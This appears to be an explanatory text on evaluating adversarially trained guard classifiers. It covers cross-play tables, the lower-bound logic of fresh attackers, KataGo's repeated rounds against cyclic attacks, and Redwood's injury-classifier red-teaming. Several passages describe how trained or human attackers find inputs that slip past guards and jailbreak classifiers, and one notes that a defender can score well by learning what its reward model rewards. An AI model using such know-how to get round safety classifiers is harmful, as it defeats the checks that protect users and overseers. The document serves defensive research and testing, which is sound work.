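Comparing classifiers at equal false-positive rates matters because any classifier can stop more attacks by blocking more requests of every kind. When attacks are rare, even a modest false-positive rate can make most alarms false. *Peer Pressure* describes a code reviewer that catches 84% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 1% of changes are flawed, only 7.8% of its alarms are correct. Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes many harmless requests. A classifier that blocks 0.1% of them will block about ten out of 10,000, give or take three.

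The model that judges whether attacks succeed should be different from the one that supplied the training rewards. Otherwise, the defender may score well because it learned what that model rewards, without having become safer. This could explain part of *MAGIC*'s lead over Self-RedTeam.

### Reading a cross-play table

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) recommends scoring every attacker against the whole population of defenders, because either side can overfit to a single opponent. A cross-play table applies the same idea to saved checkpoints.

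In the three invented tables below, attacker 1 trains against guard 1, guard 2 trains against attacker 1, and so on. Each new attacker succeeds 70% of the time against the current guard, and the next guard cuts that attacker's success rate to 10%. All three tables therefore have identical training curves.

Cycling:

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 | Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
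| Attacker 2 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Attacker 3 | 10% | 40% | 70% | 10% |

Forgetting:

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 | Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Attacker 2 | 75% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Attacker 3 | 80% | 75% | 70% | 10% |

Steady progress:

| | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 | Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 70% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Attacker 2 | 75% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
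| Attacker 3 | 80% | 75% | 70% | 10% |

The upper right of each table shows how often old attackers succeed against newer guards. These rates keep falling if the guards are making steady progress. With cycling and forgetting, attacker 1 succeeds as often against guard 4 as it did against guard 1.

Cycling and forgetting differ in the lower left of the tables, where new attackers are tested against older guards. In the cycling table, which comes from latest-only training in the three-by-three game, attacker 3 beats guard 3 but fails against guard 1, so training has replaced one weakness with another. In the forgetting table, new attackers beat all the older guards, so there is no sign of that. The guard may still lack the capacity to resist every attack at once, which the developer can check by training a fresh guard on all the attacks together.

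Real tables are harder to interpret. In the table by Man and colleagues, different attackers were strongest against different guardrails, which may be a sign of cycling, but they measured attacker strength on the training tasks.

Noise can also look like cycling. The cross-play table in *Peer Pressure* is based on 120 attempts per pairing, which leaves an uncertainty of 4 to 9 points either way. The paper considers counting the pairs of defenders in which each did better than the other against some attacker, but noise alone would produce about 14 such pairs out of 15, so the count can't distinguish cycling from steady progress.

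A more useful check is to estimate one overall strength for each attacker and each defender, predict every entry from those strengths, and compare the predictions with the actual entries. Here, the variance of the differences was six times what sampling noise would produce. That suggests some specialization on top of general progress, although rates close to zero can have a similar effect.

### Why a fresh attacker gives only a lower bound

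Even the steady-progress table doesn't show that guard 4 is robust. It blocks 90% or more of the attacks from every attacker in the table, but so did guards 2 and 3 against the attackers that existed when they finished training. If the pattern continues, attacker 4 will succeed 70% of the time.

A fresh attacker tests this directly. If x′ is the fresh attacker and y is the finished classifier, then

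S(x′, y) ≤ max over x of S(x, y)

because the strongest possible attacker does at least as well as the one that somebody happened to train. Subtracting the value v of the game from both sides gives

S(x′, y) − v ≤ exploitability of y

A fresh attacker's success therefore gives a lower bound on how exploitable the classifier is, but its failure proves little, because a longer search or a different starting point might have worked. For a guard model, v is usually unknown too, so the developer can only report the attacker's success rate as a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

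A result such as "3% attack success" should be reported with the attacker's training compute. A curve of attack success against training compute is more useful, because a curve that is still rising suggests that more training would make the attacker more successful. A flat curve is only weak evidence of robustness. One attacker trained against a Go program made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that also worked when the program searched much further ahead.

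### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) starts from that attacker, which beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole group. Amateur players can easily learn to avoid this trick, called the cyclic attack.

Each round of their training had two steps:

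1. KataGo trained until its win rate against the newest attacker levelled off. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself.
2. The attacker trained against the frozen new version of KataGo until it won most games at a chosen level of difficulty or ran out of compute.

KataGo's games from all earlier rounds stayed in its training data, so this was not strictly latest-only training. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned to keep the old games, but they think doing so helped KataGo resist old attackers. The attacker's old games dropped out of its own training data during each new round.

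After nine rounds, the cross-play table seemed to show steady progress. When KataGo could search at least a little before each move, its newer versions usually beat all earlier attackers. Most newer attackers also beat older versions of KataGo.

The exceptions were attackers 5, 6 and 8, which did poorly against the versions they had trained on. A developer could have concluded that those versions were robust, but attacker 9 later beat every version. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker attackers got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked. The researchers were also severely short of compute, since training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took only 282.

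They then tested the final version of KataGo against attacker 9, which continued from attacker 8, and two separately trained attackers. The separately trained two had never played any version from rounds 1 to 8, though they weren't strictly fresh because they began from older checkpoints. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

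| Attacker | Starting point | Total training, GPU-days | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | Early attacker that hadn't yet found the cyclic attack | 1,401 | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| "Stall" | Original cyclic attacker | 2,434 | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |
| Attacker 9 | Attacker 8 | 7,337 | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |

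If both sides play each colour equally often, the value of the game is 50%. The 91% win rate therefore means the final program is exploitable by at least 41 percentage points at 512 visits.

At 4,096 visits, the two separately trained attackers won only 4% and 5% of games, while attacker 9 won 59%. Testing with only the first two would have made KataGo look more robust than it was, so a tester should continue training the last attacker as well as starting new ones. All three attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, so nine rounds of training against its variants hadn't taught KataGo to defend against the attack in general.

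Whether these attacks took little compute depends on the comparison. Tseng and colleagues point out that the atari attacker used less than 5% of the compute behind the final program, but that total includes KataGo's original training. The nine rounds that produced the final program took about 4,400 GPU-days, counting both sides but not attacker 9, and the atari attacker used nearly a third as much.

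The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final version lost 66% of its games against the version the experiment started from. A developer who looked only at the results against attackers would have missed this.

### What carries over to classifiers?

In some ways, Go should be an easier setting for defence than text. The rules decide who won, so there is no judge to make mistakes. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and playing robustly doesn't have to conflict with playing well. If defence is hard in Go, it probably won't be easy for a guard model that reads arbitrary text.

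Other differences favour the guard. A Go program makes a long series of moves and can lose the game through one blunder, whereas a guard can make a single decision about a whole exchange. The Go attackers could also query the program's network as often as they liked, while a company can limit attempts and close accounts. A classifier has no exact equivalent of more search, though sending suspicious exchanges to a larger second-stage classifier also uses extra compute on hard cases. So the win rates in Go can't predict attack success rates against guards.

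The lesson that tests on fixed attacks can overstate robustness carries over better. KataGo's developers added positions from two known attackers to its training. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the retrained program for 293 GPU-days, and the adapted attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Adaptive attackers have often broken defences that looked strong in tests against fixed attacks only.

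The Go results also suggest holding out two kinds of attack from training. Holding out a whole family, as Wallace and colleagues did with types of task for GPT-5.6, tests whether the classifier generalizes broadly. Holding out some variants of a family, while training on others, tests whether the classifier learned the underlying idea, and KataGo failed this kind of test.

### Measuring the time needed to find a failure

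Before trained attackers became common, people did much of the searching for attacks. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model added one sentence to each short story excerpt, and a classifier had to block every added sentence in which a character got hurt.

The classifier went through three rounds of attack:

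1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also got through.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything found so far. They removed ordinary examples to keep the total at 166,210, so later classifiers trained on better data without using a larger dataset.

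Ordinary tests showed little difference between the classifiers: on about 100,000 new examples, each missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. To make the main comparison fair, they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without revealing which one it was.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
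|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifiers had similar false-positive rates, from 24.5% to 27.8%, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more text. Rates this high would be unacceptable in a guard for a chatbot, but here the language model could write another sentence when one was blocked.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks written for the others, in effect an early cross-play table. Later classifiers missed fewer of the attacks written for earlier ones. Attacks written for the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly ones that earlier classifiers shared and training had not removed.

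Time to failure depends on who is searching and what they count as a failure. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases of injury, especially against the stronger classifiers. Members of the research team, who searched differently, found more blatant cases.

A few months later, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. He explained that the team had hoped to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. Doubling a search time of 13 minutes is far from that goal, and he acknowledged that the project had fallen short.

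In newer work, trained attackers do most of the searching, and researchers can state budgets in GPU-days or attempts instead of minutes. *Peer Pressure* gives each variant of its code-review method the same 2,000 attacks to train on. In its control with a frozen attacker, the defender was 60.8% accurate on unfamiliar software, compared with 64.8% when the attacker kept learning.

The researchers also used the method to train a jailbreak guard. Its attack success rate was 4.6% according to one judge and 5.3% according to another, compared with 8.9% and 9.6% for WildGuard, an existing guard of the same size. Neither judge was involved in the training rewards. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the new guard refused 3.8% and WildGuard refused 4.2%. But the 1,725 test prompts were fixed, so the attack success rates don't show how well an attacker could do after training against the finished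 guard.
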